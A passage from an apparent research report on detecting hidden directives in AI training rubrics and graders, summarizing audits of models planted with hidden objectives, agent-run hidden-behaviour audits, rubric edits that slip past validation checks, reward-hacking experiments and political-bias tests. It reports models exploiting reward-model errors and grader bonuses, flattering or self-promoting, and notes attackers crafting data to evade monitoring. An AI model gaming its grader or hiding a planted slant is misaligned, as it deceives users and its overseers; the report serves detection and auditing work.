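Models trained on these diluted mixtures still showed the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of the conversations that met the condition. The black-box techniques found almost nothing, even when the auditor knew the politician's name. The monitor did better, and Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation.

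That holds as long as false alarms are few. In each mixture, the monitor gave its top rating to two harmless conversations, or roughly 2% of them. It caught perhaps 40% of the planted ones, based on how many a random sample of 100 should contain. If both rates stayed the same while the planted share fell to 0.1%, only about one flag in 50 would point to a planted conversation. The counts behind this estimate are tiny, so it shows little more than the direction of the problem.

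The planted conversations were also unusually easy to spot because they encouraged political violence. A general-purpose monitor would be unlikely to flag a conversation in which the assistant suggests its maker's storage service. Lamerton and Roger add that an attacker could craft training data to evade monitoring altogether. When a developer trains with a rubric, there may be no planted examples to find, because the model writes its own answers and the slant comes from how they are scored.

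### What extra access was worth

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a 2025 exercise at Anthropic in which some auditors had the training data and others did not. One group trained a model to behave in ways it had learned reward models score highly, even where users would not want it to. The group invented 52 scoring errors for the model to exploit, such as extra credit for recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's odd habit of ending poems with verses about the poem itself to these invented errors and identify more than 90% of them.

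Three teams had the model's parameters and samples of its training data, and all three succeeded. On the first team, one researcher needed 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features a person can interpret. The second team took 31 researcher-hours.

The third team took 10 hours. It questioned the model and searched the data but never looked inside the model. It sampled hundreds of answers and found repeated mentions of reward models and an "Oxford study". The team was about to search for the study when it found the planted documents through another lead, an invented name that recurred in the data. Only about 450 of the 4.5 million documents were planted.

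The fourth team could only ask the model questions. After more than 70 researcher-hours, it had found fewer than 15% of the behaviours and had not identified their cause. It came close in places. For example, the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average. If the team had asked about the invented Oxford study by name, the model would have described the scoring errors in detail. The team needed to know what to ask, which is the same difficulty that a small f creates in the formula.

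Marks and colleagues are cautious about the comparison. Only four teams took part, and they differed in size and experience. The training data also described the scoring errors in plain words, which may have made the task unrealistically easy for anyone who could search it. None of the teams received the criteria used to score the model's answers, so the exercise did not test rubric review. It does show that investigators can use written training material to find the right question to ask, and they might be able to use grader prompts in the same way.

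Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent in *AuditBench*, which let them run more than 11,000 audits. They built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these resemble value directives: a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, summaries that promote the model itself, scepticism about laws to regulate AI, and praise for work by Anthropic's researchers but not necessarily for anyone else's. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

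With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. Three black-box tools raised that considerably. In each, a second model wrote a varied batch of prompts and returned all the replies to the agent:

- continuing plain text outside the chat format (58.0%);
- writing the user's next message in place of the assistant's (53.2%);
- continuing an answer from opening words that the tool supplied (51.6%).

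When the agent had to write the prompts for these techniques itself, its success rate stayed at about 35%. It often ignored the tools or used them badly. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped on some models, but none matched the best black-box tools overall.

Such a tool helped expose the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. Ordinary questioning rarely did, because the model behaved normally with everyone else. When the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then made the same claim, saw the flattery and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another. The tool effectively raised f by revealing which users to imitate.

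Success across all the tools ranged from 51.3% on the group of models that was easiest to audit to 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Flattery and self-promotion were easy to find because they showed up in most conversations. In a summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues list the preference for Russia among the behaviours that ordinary prompting often misses.

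The agent sometimes misinterpreted a telltale answer. One model grew more excitable as a conversation went on, and agents misread this as sycophancy even though a set of transcript summaries described it directly. A successful audit might also include nine wrong guesses, which somebody would have to investigate before finding the right one. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable agent would probably do better, as Sheshadri and colleagues suggest.

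### From a measured slant to its cause

A test showing that a model favours one side does not by itself establish who caused the slant or whether anyone intended it. Some innocent causes, such as the pretraining text, do not show in the model's answers. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks Llama already had, so even in their controlled setting an agent could report a real quirk that nobody had planted.

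The Grok tests provide unusually good evidence about cause because xAI publishes Grok's system prompts. The reporters could ask the same questions under different prompts and see how the answers changed. Only the developer could run the equivalent experiment on a rubric, which would require training the model once with the suspect line and once without it. Even that experiment would show only the line's effect, not who wanted it included.

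CITP's second audit shows that, without such an experiment, a change in a model's behavior can have several possible explanations. ChatGPT became more likely to name a candidate after the vote, and CITP could not tell why. A rule about upcoming elections might have lapsed. The questions had also changed, from "who should I vote for" to "who should I have voted for". Before the election, 78% of voting-advice answers cited Democracy Works, a non-profit source of official voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, and afterwards none did. CITP cannot show that losing this source caused the change in ChatGPT's answers.

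There are also several possible reasons why most of the named candidates were Democrats. The questions covered priorities such as childcare costs and corporate corruption, and a model that compared the candidates' stated positions might pick Democrats on those issues without any directive. On a set of news questions that CITP asked in both rounds, the AI judges placed the answers about 0.9 points towards the Democratic side each time. That steady score could come from ChatGPT, the events in the news or the judges.

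In Anthropic's exercise, the team that could only question the model got stuck at the same point, unable to rule out that the developer had directly trained each odd habit into it. Marks and colleagues point out that inspecting the training data would often have settled the matter, because the examples read like normal chat and did not demonstrate all of the habits.

Repeated testing can at least narrow the search. If a model's answers change between two audits, a reviewer with access to the developer's records can request every edit made to the system prompt, the sources and the grader prompts between those dates. For ChatGPT's voting advice, that period was the eight days between 3 and 11 November.

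## Reading a rubric for hidden directives

A reviewer can have access to every grader prompt and still miss a directive. Few studies have directly tested how often this happens. The closest evidence is in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* by Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), where judges who compared two rubrics tended to prefer the one that had made the grader less accurate. Those edits were subtle, though, and many directives would not be. A line that names a political party is much easier to notice than a weight changed from 2 to 3.

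### Five forms a directive can take

A criterion that names its beneficiary is the easiest to spot. If a rubric for questions about tax includes "presents the Harbour Party's plan as the responsible choice", a reviewer can recognise the directive knowing only that the Harbour Party is a political party. Company names take more knowledge. An outsider may not realise that "Larkspur" is the developer's own storage service, and the line from the cloud company's rubric, "mentions our services where relevant", contains no name. With a list of the developer's products, subsidiaries and partners, a reviewer can have a program search every criterion for those names and for words like "our". Large sets of criteria make this necessary, since reading the 48,562 that Chen and colleagues count in HealthBench would take about 800 hours at a minute each. Many of the hits will be harmless. For example, a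 rubric for a question about who won an election has to name the winner.

A list of approved sources also names organizations, but usually not the one that benefits. Suppose the rubric for housing questions gives a point for citing any of eight newspapers and research institutes. All eight are respectable, and six have campaigned against rent control. The list doesn't show this, so the reader has to know the outlets' politics or look them up. To judge whether six out of eight is suspicious, the reader also needs the longer list the author chose from. If the author started with 20 outlets, evenly divided on rent control, a random draw of eight would include six or more opponents about one time in twelve. That is a reason to ask how the author chose, but only weak evidence of a hidden directive.

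Changing a criterion's weight can change which answers a rubric favors without changing its wording. For example, a rubric for questions about employment law might have two criteria, "explains the worker's rights" and "explains the employer's costs", each with a weight of 2. If one answer scores 0.9 on rights and 0.4 on costs, and another scores the reverse, they tie. If somebody raises the weight on costs to 3, the second answer wins by 3.5 to 3.0. Both criteria and the new weight are reasonable, so a reviewer who sees only the current version has no reason to object. They need the previous version to see that the weight changed, and some scored answers to check whether this changed any rankings.

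A missing criterion doesn't even leave a number to question. If someone deleted "states the main drawbacks of each option" from the cloud company's rubric for product comparisons, an answer that recommends the company's storage and leaves out its slow customer support would lose no points. Chen and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of rubrics, because a grader with an explicit list of points to check is free to ignore everything else. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports something similar from training on medical and science questions, where even strong graders working from a rubric favoured answers that judges without the rubric rated worse overall. A reader can find a deletion by comparing versions of the rubric. If the criterion never existed, the best comparison may be a neighbouring rubric, such as the one for questions about a rival's products,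 which might include the line about drawbacks.

Examples are the hardest part of a rubric to judge by eye. Suppose a grader prompt on housing policy contains six sample answers with their marks. The three with high marks support rent control, and the three with low marks oppose it and also contain factual errors. Every mark is correct because the slant comes from which answers the author chose, so a reader who checks the samples one at a time will approve all six. Comparing them side by side reveals the pattern but doesn't show whether it was deliberate. If each sample were equally likely to take either side, six samples would line up this neatly about 3% of the time (2 chances in 64), so a developer with 100 such prompts should expect about three by accident. The reader would learn more from the pool of answers the author chose from, or from a second set of samples with the two sides swapped.

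### Working through the criteria

A reviewer who has a developer's rubrics, its published spec and its edit history can proceed in four steps.

1. Match each criterion to a clause of the spec. "Gives the correct dose" belongs under a clause about accuracy. Then work in the other direction, taking each clause and looking for the criteria that enforce it. Without an earlier version or a neighbouring rubric, this is the main way to notice a missing criterion.
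2. Flag every criterion that has no matching clause. Many of these will be innocent, because no spec covers every formatting rule.
3. Compare successive versions of the whole grader prompt, including the weights, the examples and the order of the text.
4. Ask whoever made each change for a reason, in writing.

The order of the text belongs in the third step because graders are sensitive to it. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes tests of models that rate AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe under a written policy. One model rated an agent's actions unsafe under the original policy and in three repeat runs, but rated the same actions safe when the researchers moved an irrelevant exception clause to the front. Even on clear-cut cases, rewording that kept the policy's meaning had an effect on verdicts of 2.7% to 3.7% for three of the four models and 21.5% for the fourth,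 a Gemini model. So an engineer can honestly describe an edit as "tidies the wording, no change in meaning" when it does change the scores.

In the fourth step, the most useful reasons are ones that the reviewer can check. If the engineer who raised the weight on employers' costs says that small businesses complained about one-sided answers, the reviewer can ask to see the complaints. A dishonest insider will probably have a plausible reason ready, so a reason alone doesn't show that a change is innocent, but it does give the reviewer a claim to test. If a change was supposed to shorten answers, but they stay the same length and recommend the company's storage more often, the reviewer has good grounds to ask again. Someone other than the person who benefits should decide whether the explanation is good enough, for the reason Banerjee and Aarne give about executives who approve their own exceptions.

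When a model writes the criteria, as GPT-4o did in the Scale AI experiment, no person can explain an individual line. The reviewer also needs to find out who wrote the model's instructions and read them. Such rubrics will often contain odd criteria that nobody planned. Chen and colleagues report that model-written rubrics tend to emphasize surface features, such as format and length, and neglect unstated requirements, such as safety limits.

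### When the matching clause is vague

The line "mentions our services where relevant" might well pass the first two steps, since a spec clause telling the model to be helpful and point out options users may not know about would seem to cover it. But the same clause would cover "mentions our competitors' services where relevant" equally well, so it can't explain why the rubric rewards only one of them. A reviewer can test any criterion by swapping the beneficiary and checking whether the clause still fits.

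Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, measured how much room OpenAI's spec leaves for different answers. They had models write questions that force a choice between two values, and selected those on which at least two of five OpenAI models gave answers three or more points apart on a seven-point scale of how strongly an answer favours one of the values. Three judge models read the full spec and decided whether each answer complied. On 17.9% of a sample of 1,000 such questions, all five answers passed by majority vote, so the spec allowed quite different answers to the same question.

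The judges, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also disagreed with one another. Any two of them gave the same verdict about 70% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, which a statistic called kappa corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For these judges it was 0.42, which implies that they would have agreed about 48% of the time by chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to different interpretations of the spec's principles and wording. The figure doesn't apply directly to rubric review, because the judges were assessing answers, whereas a reviewer matches lines of a rubric. But both tasks depend on deciding what a clause covers, and two honest reviewers could easily reach different conclusions about the same line.

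People seem to agree more when they work from a fixed list of faults. In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues defined eight ways rubrics fail and had annotators label rubrics independently. Pairs of annotators agreed 87% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.64. All eight are faults of quality, such as unreliable scoring, and none covers hidden interests. A similar checklist of the forms a directive can take might make reviewers more consistent, though this is only a guess from that result.

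### Rubrics that read well and grade badly

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, point out that a plausible rubric may reward an optional style or penalise a valid alternative. Ding and colleagues show how large the effect can be in graders that use a written rubric to pick the better of two answers. Developers often check such a rubric on a validation set, a collection of answer pairs for which people have already recorded their preferences. They then use it on other questions, where they have no human judgements.

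Ding and colleagues call the problem "rubric-induced preference drift" and define it by two conditions. After an edit to the rubric, the grader's agreement with the reference judgements holds up on the validation set, but it falls on a second, target set. If A is the share of pairs on which the grader agrees with the reference, R the original rubric and R′ the edited one, the conditions are

A(R′, validation) ≥ A(R, validation) − ε

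A(R′, target) < A(R, target) − τ

where ε is a small tolerance and τ is the smallest fall that counts as drift. Because of the first condition, the developer's usual check gives no warning.

In the worst case, validation accuracy for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B rose from 0.686 to 0.706 while its target accuracy fell from 0.826 to 0.547. Each set had 1,000 pairs, and guessing between the two answers would have scored about 0.5. The same edited rubric also lowered target accuracy from 0.822 to 0.605 for Google's Gemma-3-27B and from 0.731 to 0.543 for DeepSeek-V3. On the other three pairs of datasets, Qwen's target accuracy fell by between 4.6 and 9.5 percentage points.

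A reader who compared the two versions would see a difference but might not object to it. Under the original harmlessness rubric, the grader considered how easily someone could act on an answer, how severe the harm might be, and whether the answer set boundaries and steered the user towards something safer. Under the edited version, a plain refusal is the safest reply to a harmful request, and any elaboration counts against an answer, even an explanation of why the act is wrong. A careful developer could sincerely hold that view. Another edited rubric reversed a verdict on the question "Do you cheat when playing games?" Both answers said no, and one added that cheating is unfair to other players. The fuller answer was preferred in the human reference and under the original rubric, but the grader chose the bare denial under the edited rubric.

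Ding and colleagues also had two language models and human judges compare pairs of rubrics, blind and in random order, and choose the better one. The models consistently preferred the edited rubrics, and the human judges favoured them too, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. One of the models, DeepSeek-V3, had also done the rewriting, so its preference is weaker evidence, but GPT-4.1-mini had no part in it. Each judge made only 30 comparisons per pair of rubrics, so even a split of 20 to 10 falls short of the usual threshold for ruling out chance. The safer conclusion is that the judges did not find the edited rubrics worse.

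The comparisons also did not test the four-step review. The models judged which rubric looked better designed, and their instructions did not mention hidden interests, a spec or an edit history. A reviewer who knew which version came first and had to get a reason for each difference would be more likely to question the new line about refusals.

### What the edits did to trained models

To test whether the drift carried over to a finished model, Ding and colleagues had the grader label 20,000 answer pairs from each set under both rubrics. They trained two copies of each small model, one on each rubric's labels, using a method that makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the two copies' answers to new questions. A 50% win rate would mean that neither copy was better.

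When trained and tested on target data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained under the edited rubric won 40.2% of comparisons on helpfulness and 41.7% on harmlessness against a copy trained under the original rubric. When trained and tested only on the validation domain, it won 43.1% and 33.7%. The grader's accuracy in that domain had held up, but two rubrics with the same accuracy can be wrong about different pairs. Separate reward models also favoured the copy trained under the original rubric, so the result does not depend on DeepSeek-V3's judgments alone.

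When asked which physical characteristics are most attractive in a partner, a model trained under the original rubric explained that attraction is subjective, while the one trained under the edited rubric declined to answer. Correcting the rubric after training would not change the model without further training.

Ding and colleagues tried three defences. The first gave the grader two or four example judgements that followed the original rubric. The second took a majority vote among three different graders. The third required an edited rubric to hold up on an additional validation set as well as the first. The table shows how many percentage points of target accuracy were still lost with each defence, compared with Qwen3-14B under the original rubric. The figures are for Qwen3-14B, except for the vote, where they are for the group of graders.

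| Target data | No defence | Example judgements | Majority vote | Second validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, real-world questions | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Helpfulness, creative writing | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Harmlessness, RMB dataset | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| Harmlessness, SafeRLHF dataset | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

The second validation set helped most in three rows but did nothing in the worst one, where the edited rubric passed the check by raising accuracy on that set from 0.869 to 0.892. Voting helped little because all three graders worked from the same edited text. The example judgements sometimes made things worse. With Gemma-3-27B as the grader, two of them lowered accuracy on the real-world questions from 0.583 to 0.512, even though they illustrated the intended behaviour. This is some evidence that a handful of examples in a grader prompt can move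 scores by several points, so a slanted set would matter.

None of the three defences involved anyone reading the rubric, so the study does not show how much reviewing the edit history would have added.

This study's edits concerned helpfulness and harmlessness, and they pushed graders towards shorter answers and refusals, which serve no party or company. So it is unclear whether equally innocent-looking wording could favour one side in politics or one firm's products. That might be harder, because the wording would have to pick out the favoured side without naming it, or easier, because people often disagree about political answers and the reference judgements would be less settled.

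A fall in accuracy is also poor evidence of intent. Ding and colleagues tuned some rubrics only for validation accuracy, as an honest engineer might. With Qwen3-14B as the grader, accuracy with these rubrics fell 4.7 points on one target set and rose 2.4 points on another.

### Which directives need measurement

*PReMISE* (2026) proposes auditing a rubric on four counts: whether it is well formed, whether its scores are stable, whether it helps a grader predict human preferences, and whether an answer can score highly while defeating the rubric's purpose. A person can judge the first by reading the rubric, but the other three require running the grader.

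Reading a rubric is enough to catch a named party or product, and a slanted source list if the reader knows the outlets. With the edit history, a reader can also see that someone changed a weight, deleted a criterion or replaced an example. That justifies asking why, but the text won't show how many scores the change affected. Reworded criteria like the ones Ding and colleagues tested are the hardest to catch by reading, because a reviewer may see the change and accept the reason for it. To find out what those edits do, someone has to score answers under both versions of the rubric, preferably pairs of answers that differ only in whom they favour.

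Choosing the right questions matters as much as deciding to test. In Ding and colleagues' worst case, accuracy on the validation set went up, so a reviewer who reran that check would have seen nothing wrong. The edit history is a better guide to what to test. If the only unexplained change in six months raised the weight on employers' costs, the reviewer should start with questions about employment law.

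## Measuring a grader's slant with matched answers

In a matched-answer test, a reviewer writes pairs of equally good answers to the same question, differing only in the party, company or person they favour. The production grader scores both answers in each pair, using the same prompt and settings as in training, and the reviewer averages the score gap over all the pairs.

Suppose the grader marks answers about housing policy from 0 to 10, and the reviewer suspects that it favours the Harbour Party over a rival, the Meadow Party. For each pair, the gap is

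d = score of the pro-Harbour answer − score of the pro-Meadow answer

With 400 pairs, the reviewer might find a mean gap of 0.15 points and a standard deviation of 1.0. Individual gaps vary a lot, and in many pairs the Meadow answer scores higher. The standard error, which measures how far the mean is likely to stray by chance, is

SE = SD / √n = 1.0 / √400 = 0.05

The mean gap is three standard errors from zero. A grader with no preference would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about once in 370 tests. Even a gap of 0.15 on a ten-point scale can reverse the order of two close answers, as the small weight on the cloud-service line can.

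### Writing two equally good answers

The simplest pair of matched answers is one text with the names swapped. For example, "The Harbour Party's rent freeze would help current tenants but discourage new building" can be repeated with "Meadow Party" in place of "Harbour Party". If the Meadow Party opposes rent control, though, the second version is false, and a lower score for it is correct. Products raise the same problem, since two storage services rarely have the same prices, data centres and support.

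*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) kept each text identical and changed only its stated author. Four models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics, then each model rated how much it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, including no stated source, "a person" and "a person from China", for a total of 192,000 ratings. A consistent difference between conditions can only come from the label. This method would miss a rubric that rewards praise for the Harbour Party, because the praise would appear in every version.

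Invented names avoid false claims, but a reviewer who compared a real company with an invented one would measure fame along with any slant. In an experiment in *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models chose among ten products with the same price, rating, review count and ingredient description. One had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and nine had made-up names. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. They were making recommendations, not grading, but a grader may well treat a familiar name the same way. This preference isn't necessarily a fault, since an established brand may be a safer choice than an unknown one. Two real rivals of similar size would make a better pair for measuring slant.

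For political positions, the reviewer can write mirrored statements instead. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with each pair on the same topic and similar in style and length. They audited the pairs for quality, but warn that the model may have added biases. Paired statements may also differ in accuracy. On climate change, for example, one side's statement may fit the scientific evidence better, and a gap in the grader's scores would then reflect accuracy as well as politics.

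Small differences in wording can produce a gap too. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), graders marked essays down for informal or non-native English, though the same changes mattered little in mathematics. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews earlier findings that AI judges also favour longer answers and are swayed by fake references and rich formatting. If the Harbour answers were slightly longer, the test would report a preference for length as a political slant. The order of the answers also matters when the grader sees them side by side. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measures this effect by changing the display order, and a reviewer can cancel it by scoring every pair in both orders.

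If the answers can't be made equal in quality, the reviewer can use human scores to measure the difference. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) describes a check that compared AI graders' scores for mathematics olympiad solutions with human scores. With this comparison, a company whose models simply wrote better solutions would not look favoured, because human graders would score those solutions higher too. Human scores are a weaker correction for political answers, which have no agreed marking scheme.

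### Separating the criteria from the grader's own leaning

A gap of 0.15 doesn't show that anyone slanted the rubric, because the underlying model might prefer Harbour answers whatever its instructions. The reviewer therefore scores the same pairs again under a neutral prompt. Roughly,

production gap = effect of the criteria + grader's own leaning + quality difference

neutral gap = grader's own leaning + quality difference

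Subtracting one from the other leaves the effect of the criteria. It also removes much of the error from imperfectly matched answers, so the second test is worth running even when the grader seems unbiased.

If the neutral prompt gives a gap of 0.10, only 0.05 is attributable to the criteria. If the difference between the two gaps also has a standard deviation of 1.0 from pair to pair, the standard error is again 0.05, and the effect is one standard error from zero. The 95% range runs from −0.05 to 0.15, so the test can't say whether the criteria favour Harbour at all. Reaching three standard errors takes

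n = (3 × 1.0 / 0.05)² = 3,600 pairs

Even then, if the true effect were 0.05, the measured effect would fall below three standard errors about half the time, because measured values scatter on both sides of the true one.

The number depends heavily on how similarly the grader treats each pair under the two prompts. The table assumes the gaps have a standard deviation of 1.0 under each prompt.

| Design | SD of the difference | Standard error with 400 pairs per prompt | Pairs per prompt for three standard errors |
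|---|---|---|---|
| Different pairs for each prompt | 1.41 | 0.071 | 7,200 |
| Same pairs, gaps correlated at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.050 | 3,600 |
| Same pairs, gaps correlated at 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.022 | 720 |

The best neutral prompt is usually the production prompt without the suspect line, or the last version before a suspect edit. The closer the two prompts are, the fewer pairs the reviewer is likely to need. A generic instruction to rate answers from 0 to 10 also removes the legitimate criteria, which can themselves produce a gap. For example, a criterion that rewards official statistics will help whichever party's answers cite more of them.

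Using a narrow set of questions also makes a slant easier to detect. If a directive adds 0.5 points to the Harbour answer only on questions about rent, and those make up a tenth of the pairs, the average effect across all pairs is 0.05 points. On rent questions alone, the effect would reach three standard errors with 36 pairs.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) gives a real example of the second run. AI judges rated the neutrality of encyclopedia articles using a definition inspired by Wikipedia's policy, which might have favoured Wikipedia. The researchers removed the definition and repeated the ratings on 100 article pairs.

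Removing a definition may not be enough if the prompt also contains examples. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes a judge that accepted or rejected answers after seeing a few marked samples. When the samples leaned towards acceptance, the judge's acceptance rate rose 20 to 30 points above the human consensus. An equal lean towards rejection didn't lower the rate. General leniency would favour neither party but could hide a slant, because a grader that accepts nearly everything gives both answers in a pair the same mark.

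A score of zero does not reliably mean neutral under any prompt. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three AI judges rated a left-leaning answer at +50.1 on average, a right-leaning one at −62.3 and a balanced one at +15.5. A reviewer who treated zero as neutral would have called the balanced answer left-leaning. Comparing scores from two prompts is safer because any fixed offset cancels out.

### Graders that lean without instructions

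Fulay and colleagues scored their paired statements with three open reward models trained on ordinary human preferences, and all three gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores. They then trained reward models solely to prefer true statements to false ones, using three model sizes and four datasets of facts, with the few explicitly political examples removed. The left-leaning statements still scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset. They found little evidence that style explained this and left the cause open.

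The lean also varied by topic. Left-leaning statements did especially well on climate, energy and labour unions, while right-leaning ones scored higher on tax. A single average can hide this variation. If a grader favoured Harbour by 0.3 points on climate and Meadow by 0.3 on tax, a test with equal numbers of climate and tax items would show a mean gap of zero.

Later work complicates the idea that reward models lean left. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score answer options from American opinion surveys and compared the highly scored options with the choices of 60 demographic groups. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Two of the seven, UltraRM and an OpenAssistant model, appear to be among those Fulay and colleagues found to lean left. The results don't strictly contradict each other, since one study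 used survey options and the other used partisan statements, but a claim that a grader "leans left" depends on the test used.

A reward model can also inherit a slant from the model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, scored every word fragment in a reward model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama tended to prefer words about freedom and achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma tended to prefer words about love and friendship. The difference remained when the team trained both kinds on identical preference data. It narrowed only after roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and even then a model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two. A reward model has no criteria to remove for a second run, so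 a fair baseline should at least be built on the same starting model.

Graders that follow written prompts have leanings too. In Germani and Spitale's experiment, the four models' agreement with the statements was generally above 90% when they saw no source. Agreement fell across all four when the label said "a person from China". On politics and international relations it fell by about 24 points for DeepSeek's model and 14 for xAI's Grok 2, but by under 3 for OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek's model rated one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and at 0% when it was attributed to a person from China. It explained that a Chinese person would be expected to support Beijing's position. On the war in Gaza, the same model agreed slightly more with statements carrying the Chinese label. A reviewer who assumed that a Chinese model would favour Chinese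 speakers would have been mostly wrong.

*Proof or Bluff?* shows that company favouritism can be just as hard to predict. OpenAI's o4-mini clearly favoured solutions from OpenAI models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 also favoured them, by 8.1%, while OpenAI's o3-mini gave them 3.7% fewer points. A bias toward the grader's own company can't explain the last two results.

Some judges show little bias. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to compare answers about international conflicts. Hiding the countries' names changed its scores only slightly, and a judge from another company produced consistent rankings.

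A grader's written reasons are a poor substitute for these tests. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), labels stating who wrote an answer or how recent it was shifted the choices of two widely used judges, and the judges' explanations often did not mention the labels. A reviewer may therefore find every reason in a score log sensible and still miss a steady preference.

### What a model learns from a biased grader

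A measured slant matters only if training passes it on. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a system called CHERRL, which adds a known preference to a grader. Their basic account of a score is

score = true quality + bias + noise

One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second judge checked for a planted feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a set format. Answers with the feature received a 0.5 bonus, which works like the cloud company's "mentions our services" line. The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on instruction-following and medical tasks, planting one preference per run, for eight runs in total.

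In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the preference. The score with the bonus kept rising, while the score without it stalled or fell. The model did not exploit the preference in the other two runs (blessings in the instruction task and the set format in the medical task), probably because it rarely produced the feature by accident and so seldom earned the bonus.

| Task | Planted preference | Training step where exploitation began | Odds ratio |
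|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Set format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Medical | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. Within each task, the model exploited a preference sooner when the feature already tended to appear in successful answers. This pattern held with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

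This strengthens the guess that a model would easily learn to name its maker's product. Good answers to a question about storage often name products, so product names would be common from the start, and models learned the preference for particular words early in both tasks. But all the planted preferences concerned style, and none favored a party or a company. The bonuses were also large, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would learn a slant as small as 0.05 points out of ten.

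The damage to overall quality was sometimes easy to miss. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and the model trained without a planted preference scored 47.4. The model that learned to use particular words scored 44.4, so a developer who compared only the scores before and after training would have seen an improvement. The damage was more obvious in the model that learned to praise itself, which fell to 36.1.

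### Political tests from Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2025 two developers published tests that resemble the matched-answer test but measure finished models. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of work from opposite political sides, such as an essay for each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Sonnet 4.5 itself 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

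OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded each reply from 0 to 1 for faults such as one-sided coverage or presenting political opinions as the model's own. The older o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI says its GPT-5 models cut bias by about 30%. Strongly worded liberal prompts drew more biased replies than strongly worded conservative ones. The models themselves could be the cause, but the liberal prompts may also have been more provocative, and so poorly matched with the conservative ones.

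Both tests change the question and rely on the grader to be fair. A matched-answer test checks the grader itself, so it keeps the question fixed and changes the answer. Paired-prompt tests that use partisan questions may also partly measure how a model adapts to the apparent user. According to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), models that leaned left under a plain prompt shifted to the right when the person asking seemed to be a conservative Republican, and those that leaned furthest left shifted most.

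Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against GPT-5. The two agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgments, compared with 85% between human raters in a similar exercise. Their agreement doesn't rule out a shared slant, though. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair that Sonnet 4.5 failed, in which one reply was polite but avoided the task. Because the same criteria can favour different answers under different graders, a reviewer has to test the exact model that scored the training answers.

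Anthropic also lists some of the traits it rewards in training. One is that nobody should be able to identify the model as conservative or liberal. The wording favours neither side, but testing whether the grader penalises recognisably liberal and conservative answers equally would require scoring matched pairs under this criterion.

### Choosing which interest to test

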